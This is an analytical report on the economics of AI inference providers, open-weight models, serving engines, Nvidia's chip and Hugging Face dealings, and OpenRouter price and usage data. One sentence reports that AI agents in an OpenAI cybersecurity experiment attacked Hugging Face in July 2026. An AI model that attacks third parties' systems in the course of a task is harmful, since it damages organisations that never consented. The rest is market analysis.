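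Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, co-wrote the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its signatories argue that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own. They also expect more competition among developers, clouds and chip makers, and say that customers can keep the value they add to a model. Huang's interest is in selling chips. According to Demaitre's *NVIDIA plans to acquire Hugging Face and keep AI development platform open* (2026), he told CNBC that cloud companies make up half of Nvidia's business and that open models largely drive the other half. Several of Nvidia's biggest customers are also developing their own chips (Fortune, 2026), so Nvidia gains from having many smaller customers.

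By August the letter had 235 signatories, including OpenAI (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*), so a company can evidently sign it without endorsing the view that closed developers have too much power.

Tuhin Srivastava of Baseten and Lin Qiao of Fireworks sell the hosting and tuning that companies would need to act on this argument. In a Baseten press release, Srivastava said he expects a future of "millions of specialized models" that companies own and build from their own data. Qiao hopes for a similar future.

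### Open weights and the price of serving them

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else and nobody can shut others out. Published weights come close, because copying them costs very little and the developer cannot recall them. However, a licence can still restrict their use, and a developer can sell some providers a head start. An hour on an H100 chip, by contrast, serves only whoever rents it. Open weights remove one barrier to entry, but a new provider still has to find chips and customers. The number of providers rose from 27 to 90 during 2025, which suggests that many firms could find both.

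When many firms sell the output of the same model weights, competition should push the price down towards cost, though how far it falls depends on how buyers choose between firms.

OpenRouter's default rule, which weights providers by the inverse square of price, shows why. Suppose *n* identical providers get all their traffic through this rule and total demand is fixed. If one of them cuts its price by 1%, its traffic rises by about ε%, where ε = 2(1 − 1/*n*). The price that earns it the most profit is then:

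price = cost × ε ÷ (ε − 1)

With five providers, the price settles at 2.7 times the cost of serving an extra token. With eighteen, it falls to 2.1 times, and further entry would never bring it below twice the cost. Buyers who always pick the cheapest provider put much more pressure on prices, so bringing prices close to cost requires customers to shop around as well as new firms to enter.

New providers can even raise costs, because they divide the traffic. In Patil's test, a token cost about two and a half times as much at ten requests a second as at 50, so five providers splitting 50 requests a second equally would each pay the higher cost. This matters most for little-used models, since a popular one has enough traffic to fill several providers' batches.

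### The free serving engines

A small company can rarely hire someone who knows how to write attention programs or spread expert blocks over 72 chips. It can buy that skill from a provider, or get much of it free by using an inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang. These engines also help new providers, which would otherwise have to write their own.

Writing an inference engine without help would be a huge job, because every model has to run on many kinds of chip. Mo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) say in *Inferact Launched* that vLLM supports more than 500 model designs and over 200 types of accelerator. That is about 100,000 possible combinations, although nobody needs all of them. More than 2,000 people have contributed code. Once the engine exists, one person's use of it doesn't leave less for anyone else, so it is a public good in the same sense as the weights.

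Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced vLLM in 2023. The university later gave the project to the PyTorch Foundation, which administers it under neutral rules. According to vLLM's *Governance Process*, the right to approve code belongs to individuals, not their employers. Twelve project leads plan the work, and if they cannot agree, five lead maintainers decide.

Three of those five, Simon Mo, Woosuk Kwon and Kaichao You, also co-founded Inferact, a start-up that had raised $150 million by January 2026. They promise that vLLM will stay open and that Inferact's optimisations will "flow back to the community". SiliconANGLE (2026) suggests, based on their launch post, that Inferact will sell a version of vLLM that it runs for customers. If so, a majority of the people who settle vLLM's disputes would have a commercial interest in protecting a paid product.

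SGLang also began among university researchers. Ying Sheng and others created it in 2023 within LMSYS, a multi-university group that became a non-profit in 2024. SGLang belongs to PyTorch's wider "ecosystem". The PyTorch Foundation says projects in this ecosystem govern themselves, so SGLang lacks the foundation's neutral administration. Sheng and Banghua Zhu later founded RadixArk, which launched in May 2026 with $100 million. RadixArk keeps SGLang and Miles, its reinforcement learning software, open and sells managed infrastructure and tools built on both.

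Both engines' licence lets anyone copy the code, change it and sell the result, so neither start-up can take back what it has already published. Either could still put its next improvements into a paid product first. Outsiders would then have to continue the free version, and more people might now do so. SGLang had just over 300 contributors when it joined PyTorch's ecosystem and more than 1,700 by July 2026, according to LMSYS's *RadixArk Joins Forces with Google to Bring Full SGLang Features to TPUs* (2026). Rival chip makers also have reason to keep SGLang neutral between their chips. Nvidia and AMD both invested in RadixArk, which is working with Google to support Google's chips.

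Delangue makes the same argument about Hugging Face: "Everyone can fork our open source if they're not happy about it." The argument is weaker there because someone who copied the hub's software would still have to move its 3 million models, pay to store them and persuade people to use the new hub.

### Keeping and moving a tuned model

Baseten promises its service "without lock-in", and RadixArk says customers keep ownership and control of their models. Owning a model is much less useful if the customer cannot move the model to another provider.

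An adapter file is easy to move between providers because it is small and most providers accept a common format called Safetensors. The provider's contract has to let the customer download the weights, and the base model's licence has to permit the new use. To keep the low price of shared serving, the customer must also find another provider that runs adapters on the same base model. The application then needs few changes because of a common request format.

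Nexithon Technologies' *Fireworks AI Wants $40 Billion. Its Last Revenue Number Is From July* (2026) disputes that customers can switch so freely: "Switching costs live in the fine-tune, and the fine-tune lives on Fireworks." That claim is too strong if the customer can download the weights, but some of what makes the model fast may well stay with the old provider. If the old provider had trained a draft model for this customer, the new provider's general one will probably predict fewer tokens correctly. The answers will be as good as before but slower until the new provider trains a better draft model.

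Moving the retuning process to another provider is harder than moving the model. Some of Fireworks' customers retune every day or every few hours, so a copy of today's weights would soon be out of date. They need to keep their training examples, tests and graders, and be able to use them with another provider's training service. A customer that has these can start again from a different base model, but one that has only the weights may be unable to improve its model.

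### Depending less on closed developers

Customers have a reason besides price to want their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic now compete with the companies that buy their models. Blackbird's *Baseten*, an essay by a Baseten investor, argues that application companies are funding their own competitors. A company with a tuned open model sends less money and data to a rival.

Open models can also help a company that never leaves its closed developer. Such a company will stay as long as

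closed price ≤ open price + value of better answers + cost of switching,

with everything measured per million tokens. Suppose it uses a billion tokens a month and an open model costs $1 per million. If the closed model's better answers are worth $2,000 a month, that adds $2 per million. If switching costs $12,000, spread over a year, that adds another $1. The closed developer can charge up to $4 before the customer leaves. If switching were free, it could charge only $3.

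Request formats and aggregators make switching easier, and aggregators let a company try an open model without signing a new contract. The company still has to rewrite prompts that suited the old model and test whether the new one does the job. For a complicated product, this may take longer than changing the code.

Most customers seem to want both kinds of model. Fireworks' press release, which the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan also published, describes companies as using open models to "complement" closed ones. Srivastava told the Wall Street Journal that customers increasingly mix the two (Dina, 2026, *Baseten raises $1.5bn at up to $13bn for AI inference*). This supports a modest version of the argument, in which customers gain bargaining power over the laboratories but keep buying from them.

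In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity experiment attacked Hugging Face. Delangue told CNBC that the company could not defend itself with closed models and used open ones instead, including Nvidia's version of a Chinese model. He was not a neutral witness, but the case shows that having a model's weights can help because no developer can refuse a request.

### What customers have done

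Fireworks AI attributes more than 95% of its tokens, or at least 38 trillion a day, to specialised models. This is good evidence that customers use tuned models for real work, but weaker evidence that capability is spreading. Fireworks claimed more than 10,000 companies as customers in 2025, but it has not said how many of them tune a model or how many switched from a closed one.

Baseten's customers include the app builder Lovable and the customer-service company Decagon. Baseten says its revenue grew twentyfold in a year while its inference volume grew fortyfold, so its revenue per unit of inference roughly halved. Customers may be getting some of the savings from cheaper serving, which would fit the argument, or they may have moved to smaller models and shorter requests. Fireworks' revenue per token rose over a similar period.

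Claims about savings are less specific. Contrary Research says Baseten can save companies up to 40% compared with running models on their own systems, but doesn't compare it with using closed models. In an earlier essay, Blackbird says that tuning an open model can halve a company's bill. Neither source gives a named customer's costs before and after the move. A fair comparison would include the cost of engineers to prepare the data, test the model and retune it, as well as the price of tokens.

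Those extra costs matter most to small companies. If tuning and testing take $10,000 of an engineer's time each month, a company that halves a $20,000 monthly bill saves nothing overall, while one that halves a $2 million bill saves $990,000.

### Spreading skill or its use

Selling a skill as a service spreads the use of the skill more than the skill itself. Mo and colleagues want running a large model to become as simple as starting a database. They write, "The complexity doesn't disappear; it gets absorbed into the infrastructure we're building." If they succeed, many more companies will be able to run strong models, most without needing anyone who understands how the serving works.

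Customers do gain some skill. Those that host Baseten's engineers may learn how to choose examples and grade answers. They are less likely to learn how to run thousands of chips, because Baseten still does that for them. People can learn more from the free engines, since anyone can study and improve the code. Expertise at the highest level is still rare. People who can approve changes to vLLM's code had typically made about 30 substantial contributions before gaining that right.

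A customer that lacks the skills to run its model easily depends on being able to switch providers if prices rise. That is enough protection while many providers compete for its business. If only a few remained, the customer would have to accept their terms even though it owned its model.

The argument holds only if prices stay close to cost after investors stop accepting thin margins, and if customers can move their models and fine-tuning to another provider. Tuned open models must also be good enough to replace closed ones in work that customers value, including at companies too small to employ a research team. And developers must keep publishing strong base models, because inference firms can spread only what others have trained and released.

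## The case that these firms concentrate capability

Inference providers depend on companies further up the supply chain, and there may be far fewer of those companies than there are providers. Eighteen firms quote prices for DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenRouter, but only DeepSeek trained it. If all eighteen run it on Nvidia's chips, a customer who switches between them still depends on DeepSeek and Nvidia.

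Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) traced dependences of this kind in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They used a language model to extract links between about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and other public pages. They call one company upstream of another if it supplies something the other needs for its AI work. Some dependences are indirect. ByteDance, for example, has accessed OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud, so a list of its direct suppliers would leave out OpenAI.

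Cen and colleagues see control concentrating at the top of the supply chain while use spreads quickly at the bottom, so the industry could be both spreading and concentrating capability. Their map traces individual links better than it measures concentration among inference firms. They began the search from 36 model providers, including Together AI and Hugging Face but not Baseten, Fireworks or Modal. The map covers the large providers most thoroughly, so these would look central even if smaller firms also had many links.

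### Tipping and foreclosure

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) explains why the market for large models could end up with very few developers. Training costs about the same however many people use the model. A developer that spends $1 billion on training must recover $1,000 from each customer if it has a million of them, but only $10 if it has 100 million. The largest developer can therefore charge less or spend more on its next model, and its lead may grow until rivals give up, a process economists call tipping.

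Korinek and Vipra's first draft, in September 2023, described a market that OpenAI dominated with GPT-4. Fourteen months later, the market had not tipped to a single firm. Sixteen laboratories had overtaken the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking, and users would have preferred the top model's answer to the runner-up's only about 55% of the time. Many observers thought that prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Economies of scale had not yet kept new firms out, though each had to find the money for training.

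Korinek and Vipra also worry about vertical integration, in which one company owns businesses at several levels of a supply chain. They expect AI developers to have growing reasons to combine with suppliers of chips and data, and with makers of consumer products, according to *AI monopolies*, a summary by Economic Policy, the journal that published their study. Integration can benefit customers because a combined company may charge less than separate companies that each add a profit margin. The danger is foreclosure, in which a company uses its control of an essential input to weaken competitors that need it. It may refuse to supply them, charge them more, deliver late or give them worse technical support.

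Suppose a chip company spends 20 cents on the chip time for a million tokens and charges an independent inference provider 60 cents for it. The provider has other costs of 20 cents and sells the tokens for $1. The chip company also owns a provider with the same other costs and price. The chip company earns 40 cents when the independent provider sells a million tokens, and 60 cents when its own provider does.

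If the chip company cuts off the independent provider, it loses 40 cents per million tokens but gains 60 cents on every million that moves to its own provider. When 80% of the business moves, it comes out 8 cents ahead for each million tokens its rival used to sell. When only half moves, because the other customers find providers that use different chips, it loses 10 cents. Cutting off the rival pays only if

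share of business that moves > u ÷ (u + d),

where u is the chip company's profit on the chip time and d is its further profit on the inference. Here the share is 40 ÷ 60, or two thirds.

With its rival gone, the chip company may also be able to raise its price. At $1.20, it earns 80 cents per million tokens. If the two providers were the same size and the chip company keeps all its existing customers, it needs only a quarter of the rival's business to break even.

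Margins on inference are thin, so d is small. If the chip company earned 5 cents on inference instead of 20, with prices unchanged, it would have to win 89% of the rival's business to break even on withholding chips. A company with large profits on chips therefore has little reason to withhold them from firms that need them.

The dominant chip company has more reason to use inference and fine-tuning firms against other chip makers. Suppose a rival spends $1 billion a year on design and software, earns $10,000 on each chip before those costs, and sells 120,000 chips, for a profit of $200 million. If the dominant company's software diverts a quarter of those sales, the rival sells 90,000 chips and loses $100 million. It may then leave the market, even if its chips are good. This is called customer foreclosure because it cuts a rival off from buyers.

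### Nvidia's chips and acquisitions

Nvidia has the largest share of the AI chip market. Știrile ProTV's *Europa nu are alternative la Nvidia* reports that Europe has no alternative of its own. In the article, Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, complains of Nvidia's "bizarre" monopoly.

Nvidia has also moved into the software and services that run on its chips. It bought Run:ai, whose software makes AI chips work more efficiently, and in December 2025 it bought SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. AI specialists feared losing access to SchedMD's software, and Nvidia promised to keep it open. Nvidia reportedly also bought OctoAI, Deci, Lepton and CentML, smaller firms that made models cheaper to run or rented out GPUs.

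Nvidia's most expensive move was a $20 billion deal in December 2025 with Groq, which designs chips for fast inference. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its top executives, but did not buy the company. The US Justice Department was later reported to be examining whether Nvidia structured the deal this way to avoid a merger review (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*).

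Justice Department officials have also explored whether Nvidia offered customers more of its AI chips if they bought its networking equipment and Groq processors too, according to NDTV. Economists call this tying. It would hurt rivals most in a shortage like that of early 2026, when on-demand H100s sold out. A cloud company that needed Nvidia's main chips would hesitate to buy inference chips from anyone else if doing so meant waiting longer for Nvidia's. The inference firms that rent from that cloud would then have fewer kinds of chip to choose from, even though Nvidia had never dealt with them directly. Reuters learned of the investigation from two unnamed people, and the department has not accused Nvidia of tying.

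Nvidia also invests in inference firms, including Fireworks, RadixArk and Baseten. Some of that money can return to Nvidia as chip sales, because inference firms can rent chips from clouds that buy them from Nvidia. At the median reserved rent, the $150 million that Nvidia reportedly put into Baseten would pay for about 5,250 H100s for a year. Analysts have become more concerned about such circular financing, according to *What are the various US federal and state probes faced by Nvidia* (2026), a Reuters summary. Critics say it makes the quality of chip makers' revenue harder to judge.

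Circular financing could also concentrate power if Nvidia's money decided which inference firms survived. Nvidia's investment in Baseten is too small to show that. Its known contribution was about 3% of the $4.8 billion that Baseten reportedly raised in its three 2026 funding rounds, so other investors would have funded Baseten without it. A minority stake can still bring Nvidia influence or early information.

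Rival chips are the main protection against Nvidia's market power. AMD has made billion-dollar deals with AI laboratories and clouds, Google designs chips with Broadcom, and Cerebras serves some of OpenAI's traffic. The free serving engines also support many kinds of chip, although getting good performance on a new one may take weeks of work.

But an independent provider cannot use all these alternatives on equal terms. OpenAI designed Jalapeño for its own models. Google also sells inference and trains models, so a provider that switches to its chips would be buying from a direct competitor instead of from a supplier that invests in its competitors. AMD's chips avoid this problem because AMD mainly sells hardware.

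Nvidia also has a reason to keep inference firms alive, because it needs more small customers. In Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal*, the portfolio manager Jed Ellerbroek estimates that about 70% of Nvidia's revenue comes from seven companies: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI. He expects Nvidia to encourage competition in cloud computing and models, so that prices there fall and "more value will accrue to the semiconductor layer".

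This is a good reason to doubt that Nvidia will starve Baseten or Fireworks of chips, but it fits the case for concentration equally well. Inference firms already pass much of their revenue on to the owners and makers of chips. Many more companies could get cheap access to strong models while a growing share of the profit went to one chip maker, which could use it to buy another company like Groq.

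### Who owns the model hub

Nvidia agreed on 3 September 2026 to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, whose hub distributes most open models. Hugging Face's revenue had reached roughly $150 million a year, according to *Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, reports* (Nolan, 2026). Nvidia is therefore paying about 86 times revenue, while investors in Fireworks paid about 17 times its run rate. Either Nvidia expects the hub to earn far more, or it values the hub's position in the supply chain more than its income. Hugging Face had turned down $500 million from Nvidia in 2025, reportedly because it didn't want a single dominant investor.

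When a programmer loads a model by name, Hugging Face's library looks for it on the company's own hub by default. *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face*, by the Italian software firm noze, explains that the hub's address is written into the library's code. Users can redirect the library to another site with a single setting, HF_ENDPOINT, but noze says nobody changes it until they need to.

In its announcement, Nvidia promised that "NVIDIA compute will not be required to build on or deploy through Hugging Face". It also promised that the hub would accept models from every developer and support other companies' chips and clouds. Outsiders can check some of these promises. Noze suggests testing whether the redirect setting still works, whether the hub keeps the interface that existing software uses, and whether developers can still publish instructions for running a model on any maker's chips.

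Nvidia could keep every one of these promises and still favour itself. It could rank models tuned for its own chips higher in search results, or take longer to fix faults that affect AMD's chips. It will also see what users download. Naveen Chhabra, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Axios that Nvidia would learn which models and designs were becoming popular weeks before the technology press did. Without that data, a rival chip maker would have to guess which models to prepare for.

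Reuters reported on 28 October 2026 that Justice Department officials had asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", how Nvidia might use the hub against rivals, and who Hugging Face's competitors are. The department routinely consults other companies about proposed mergers, so the questions do not mean that it has found a problem. It was still reviewing the deal in late November, according to the Reuters summary. France is separately investigating Nvidia on antitrust grounds. MLex's *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line* predicts that US and EU reviewers will focus on whether the hub stays neutral between chips. Neither the US nor the EU had announced a decision by early December, and Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

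Promises also depend on who runs the company. Jensen Huang, the main champion of open models at Nvidia, resigned as chief executive in November. His departure raised doubts about the purchase and Nvidia's commitment to open models, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026). Delangue said Hugging Face would keep fighting for open-source AI whoever led Nvidia. Huang had returned by 24 November, but a future chief executive could drop a promise that exists only in a blog post.

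A regulator could make the promises binding as a condition of approving the deal, but a company that operates in several countries may be unable to comply with every country's rules. China attached seven conditions to Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox, completed in 2020, and kept two of them secret. In September 2025 Chinese authorities made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Huang confirms Nvidia's 'nonpublic' deal with China*. Nvidia said the findings concerned its compliance with American export controls.

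A regulator can also sue to block a deal, as the Federal Trade Commission did in December 2021 over Nvidia's $40 billion purchase of Arm. Nvidia abandoned the purchase two months later. But that deal threatened the supply of an input, because Nvidia's direct competitors used Arm's designs in their chips. Hugging Face distributes models that run on those chips, so the theory of harm in a Hugging Face deal would be customer foreclosure, meaning that rival chipmakers would lose access to customers.

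Companies that use open models can protect themselves with fairly little effort by keeping a mirror, which is a copy of the hub's files on another server. Most need to copy only the few models they run. At a gigabit per second, the 35-gigabyte example model takes less than five minutes to download. It is better to copy the whole entry than just the weights, because the notes give the recommended settings and may explain how to run the model on other chips. The notes for GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, covered Huawei's Ascend chips from the day it was released.

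A mirror gives less protection to the developer of a new model, because that developer wants to reach Hugging Face's 18 million users. A rival chip maker has the same problem, since it needs developers to find the versions of models made for its chips. Each could publish elsewhere, but few users would look there until many others had moved. Nvidia would risk starting such a move if it openly favoured its own chips. Michael Monaghan, a partner at the fund company Founder ETFs, told Axios that developers stay on the hub because it is neutral. Quiet favouritism would be less likely to drive them away, because it would be hard to detect.

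Stripe, a payments company, bought OpenRouter, the leading aggregator, for more than $7 billion, according to Nolan. Stripe is not known for making chips or training models, so it has less reason than Nvidia to favour a particular supplier.

### Relying on a few open-weight developers

Few developers publish models strong enough to replace the leading closed ones, and many of them are Chinese, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and Alibaba with its Qwen models. According to Nolan, Moonshot's Kimi K3 rivals leading American models on benchmarks at a much lower cost, which has added to worries in Washington about national security and losing the AI race. If officials restricted Chinese models, American inference firms could lose some of their best products even though the developers were still willing to publish them.

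Developers may also stop publishing their models' weights because their interests change. Korinek and Vipra give two reasons why Meta gave its Llama models away. Meta earned its money from advertising, so free models did not undercut its main business. It had also entered the market late with a model that was clearly behind the leaders, and publishing the weights was its only way to be relevant. The second reason no longer applies once a developer catches up with the leaders, and the first does not apply to developers whose main business is selling access to models.

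A developer can keep publishing its models and still gain power over their users through licence terms. Meta's licence excluded companies with 700 million or more monthly users. The licence for GLM-5.3 is close to the permissive MIT licence, but noze notes that it has a clause with a $10 billion threshold. Such terms affect only very large companies so far, but a developer could lower the threshold for its next model.

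Some developers already charge inference firms for early access to a model. The fee is usually 15 to 30% of revenue, which would take between a third and two thirds of the gross profit of a firm with a 45% gross margin before the fee. A firm can wait for the free release instead, but by then a rival with a ten-day lead may have won the customers who most wanted the model.

Nvidia is the most obvious alternative source of open models. It has published more than 500 models on Hugging Face, more than anyone else, and recently added two to its Nemotron family. Mint, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in August Nvidia also announced a $6 billion deal with Poolside to support open AI development in the United States. Stan reports that Nvidia is in talks to increase its stake in Reflection AI, another developer of open models, or to take it over. If Chinese developers stopped publishing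 models or American firms could no longer use them, a provider might get its chips, base models and access to the hub from Nvidia or companies it funds.

The best reply is that nobody can recall weights already published, and a new licence generally governs only later versions. This protects existing products, but it helps less with customers who retune often to use better base models, because an old model falls further behind as closed ones improve.

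Korinek and Vipra's account of Meta also suggests that new open-weight developers may replace those that stop, because developers behind the leaders can win users by publishing weights. Such developers could appear quickly in 2023 and 2024, as the 16 laboratories that overtook GPT-4 show. Whether they keep appearing depends on the cost of training. If only five companies can afford to train a competitive model, and all five can sell access at a profit, there may be no developer with a reason to publish its weights.

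### Cursor and access to closed models

A closed developer can withdraw a model that customers already use. SpaceX bought the code editor Cursor in mid-August 2026 for $60 billion. On 28 August OpenAI announced that it would end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November and would not supply new ones before then. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it made the decision because it did not trust companies run by Elon Musk. SpaceX now also owns Twitter and xAI. OpenAI said that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service.

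OpenAI's contract with Cursor let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the most the contract allowed. Cursor would have had to move every customer who relied on OpenAI's models to something else in that time.

OpenAI never cut off Cursor's access. On 12 November it extended that access without setting a new cut-off date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed the editor Grok Build. Under the agreement, the editor will offer OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including Astra, with stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their output, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

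Both sides of the concentration argument can cite this episode. OpenAI sells its own coding tool, Codex, and SpaceX trains the competing Grok models, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to deny Cursor its models. Its stated reason was also plausible, because SpaceX could have used their output to train Grok. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much each motive mattered, which is one reason courts and regulators find refusals to supply hard to judge.

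OpenAI's reversal suggests that a developer also loses by cutting off a popular customer. TechCrunch, cited by Clubic, speculated that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX hoped to rent data-centre space to OpenAI. As in the chip example, OpenAI would have lost its profit on every Cursor user who switched to another company's model, and gained only from those who moved to OpenAI's own tools.

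Cursor was also better placed than most customers. It had tuned models running at Fireworks, which OpenAI could not switch off, and its parent company could bargain with OpenAI. An application company that uses a single closed model lacks both advantages. So do customers who reach closed models through a catalogue such as Baseten's, because they hold no weights to take elsewhere. OpenAI and SpaceX have not disclosed the price or the details of the new protections, so smaller companies cannot tell what terms would secure their access.

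## Who gets the usage and the revenue

Market data can test parts of both cases. Most of the public data comes from OpenRouter, which publishes how many tokens pass through each model and provider. Most other sellers keep these figures private. The number of providers on OpenRouter grew quickly in 2025. Open-weight models were far cheaper than closed ones that year, but closed models earned nearly all the revenue. During 2026 open-weight models overtook closed ones in tokens, though closed models still earned most of the revenue.

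### Providers and prices in 2025

Demirer and colleagues collected their data from OpenRouter's website and from copies of it saved in the Internet Archive. They compared models using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines eight benchmarks. Only about half of the models have scores, but those models account for 87% of the tokens. They also used Microsoft's records of what business customers ran on its AI Foundry service between July 2023 and June 2025. Two of the four economists worked at Microsoft and one at Amazon, and both companies sell inference.

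The number of providers that had ever appeared on OpenRouter rose from 27 in November 2024 to 48 in April 2025 and 90 in December. Because this count is cumulative, it could not fall when a firm left. Many of the newcomers offered the same popular models. In the month to early December, 14 open models had ten or more providers each, while 137 had only one. A customer using one of those 137 models could not switch to another provider on OpenRouter, even though anyone could download the weights.

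Demirer and colleagues compared prices by fitting an equation to 152 models that predicts the logarithm of a model's price from its benchmark score, its context length and whether it is open. In their main version, being open lowers the logarithm by 2.00, so an open model costs about 87% less than a closed model with the same score and context length (*e*^(−2.00) ≈ 0.135). Other versions give 85 to 91%.

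Open models' prices also changed more often. Weighted by tokens, the price at a given provider changed in 10.5% of weeks for an open model and 0.9% for a closed one. Providers of the same open model often charged very different prices, while sellers of the same closed model nearly always charged the same. This supports the argument that open weights create price competition, but that competition had little effect on the list prices of closed models.

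Open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% in December, so their low prices did not win them a lasting gain in share. Demirer and colleagues, who report these figures, also write that the share stayed below 30%, which contradicts their August figure. They attribute the fall to closed models from xAI, especially Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap, fast coding model. A closed developer can evidently win back customers by selling a cheap model of its own.

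Demirer and colleagues also measured how customers respond when one provider of an open model changes its price relative to others selling the same model on the same day. They found an elasticity of −1.11, which means that a provider that cuts its price by 10% sells about 12% more tokens and takes in about 1% more revenue. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of roughly −0.7 to −1.5.

That is a weak response for a marketplace built to make switching easy. OpenRouter's default inverse-square rule would by itself produce an elasticity of −2 in this comparison. Many customers probably name the provider they want, or choose one for speed or reliability. If −1.11 were the whole response, a provider could maximise its profit by charging at least ten times its cost, which is hard to reconcile with the industry's thin margins. Customers probably react more strongly over several months than from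 one day to the next. The estimate also measures mostly how customers move between sellers, so it is weak evidence about total demand for AI.

A later version of the study appeared in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026. Peng is no longer an author, and Demirer and colleagues now use only OpenRouter's data. Their new abstract still reports the growth in providers and the discount of about 90%, but leaves out the elasticity and the results on how many models each firm uses. In a passage quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, they point out that computer and smartphone buyers got much better products at modestly lower prices, whereas AI buyers have had large improvements in both quality and price. Firms have used the savings partly to move to better models. The median token on OpenRouter came from a model scoring 0.30 in January 2025 and from one scoring 0.44 at the end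 of the year.

### Closed models' share of the money

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) uses OpenRouter data from May to September 2025 to compare usage with revenue. Open models handled 20.7% of the tokens and earned 4.2% of the revenue. Weighted by usage, closed models cost about six times as much per token. Open models scored about 90% as high as closed models on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions.

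In the week of 14 September, Anthropic's models earned $2.7 million through OpenRouter, Google's $831,000 and OpenAI's $359,000. DeepSeek's models earned $76,000, the most for any developer of open models. These figures are revenue by model, so DeepSeek's includes money that went to independent providers running its models.

After adjusting for price and benchmark scores, Nagle and Yue found that open models got 63 to 88% less usage than closed ones. The result was less certain when they let the effect of benchmark scores differ between open and closed models. They suggest that customers may value qualities that benchmarks miss, such as safety or a reliable style, or may want an established company to hold responsible if something goes wrong. The cost of switching may deter some customers. Others may not know that a cheaper model exists, or may wrongly believe that using an open model exposes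 their data.

Microsoft's records give some support to the idea that switching is difficult. By mid-2025, slightly more than half of its AI Foundry customers used a single model in a given month, according to Demirer and colleagues. Most of the others sent over 90% of their tokens to one model. Microsoft's service mainly offered OpenAI's models at the time, so its customers had less choice than OpenRouter's.

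### The $24.8 billion estimate

Nagle and Yue estimate that customers worldwide could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by using open models more. They took each closed model that had an open alternative with a higher benchmark score and a lower price, and calculated the saving from moving all its traffic to that alternative. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B scored 0.75 on GPQA and cost $0.18 per million tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.67 and cost $2.00. Customers still used GPT-4.1 far more.

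They repeated the exercise with four benchmarks and three ways of choosing the alternative. Customers would have saved between 57 and 80% of what they spent on OpenRouter, with a median of 70.6%. Nagle and Yue then applied that median to an estimate of all spending on model access in 2025:

$35.1 billion × 70.6% = $24.8 billion

The calculation assumes that a model with a higher benchmark score is at least as good for whatever the customer is doing. But a small difference in reliability can outweigh the savings from a lower price. If a company runs 10,000 jobs that use 10,000 tokens each, moving from GPT-4.1 to Qwen would cut its bill from $200 to $18. If Qwen fails on one more job in every hundred, and each failure costs $2 of someone's time, the extra failures cost $200, which is more than the $182 saved. Nagle and Yue acknowledge this and describe their figure as the value that customers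 place, knowingly or not, on everything other than price and benchmark scores.

The $35.1 billion is uncertain too. It starts from an estimate by Menlo Ventures, which has invested in OpenRouter, that customers spent $8.6 billion in the first half of the year. They would have had to spend three times that in the second half for the total to reach $35.1 billion. Two other methods gave market sizes of $42.7 billion and $60.4 billion, so Nagle and Yue's estimates of the savings range from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. The calculation also assumes prices would stay the same while a large part of the market moved to open models, although providers would need many more chips to serve the added demand.

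Some of the savings don't depend on open weights, either. Nagle and Yue note that some customers could have saved money by moving to a newer, cheaper closed model. They found that users of open models would pay only $350 million to $1.23 billion more a year if those models did not exist. This second estimate is a better guide to what open models were saving customers in 2025, though it leaves out any pressure they put on closed developers' prices.

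### Open-weight models in 2026

Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs a gateway that passes its customers' requests to AI models. Open-weight models handled 11% of the gateway's tokens in April 2026 and 29% in June, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). Their share rose to 36% in July (Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls*) and reached a record 62% on 22 August (Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*, 2026).

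By mid-2026 the share was higher still on OpenRouter, where open-weight models had 69.1% of the tokens from models that could be classed as open or closed, according to Tunguz in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*. He adds that open models still handle only a fraction of all inference.

OpenRouter's own figures show a similar pattern. In its *AI Model Rankings* (2026), with data to 15 September, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked first by tokens, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was the only other closed model from a US laboratory in the top ten. Together they had 24% of the top ten's tokens. Anthropic had no model in the top ten. The other eight models came from DeepSeek, Tencent, Z.ai, Xiaomi and Nvidia, which all publish weights, though one was a preview whose weights may not have been public.

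Spending shifted to open-weight models more slowly than usage did. Their share of spending on Vercel's gateway rose from less than 4% in June to nearly 9% in July, the highest Vercel had recorded. Only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production in June, so a fairly small group of companies may have produced much of the growth.

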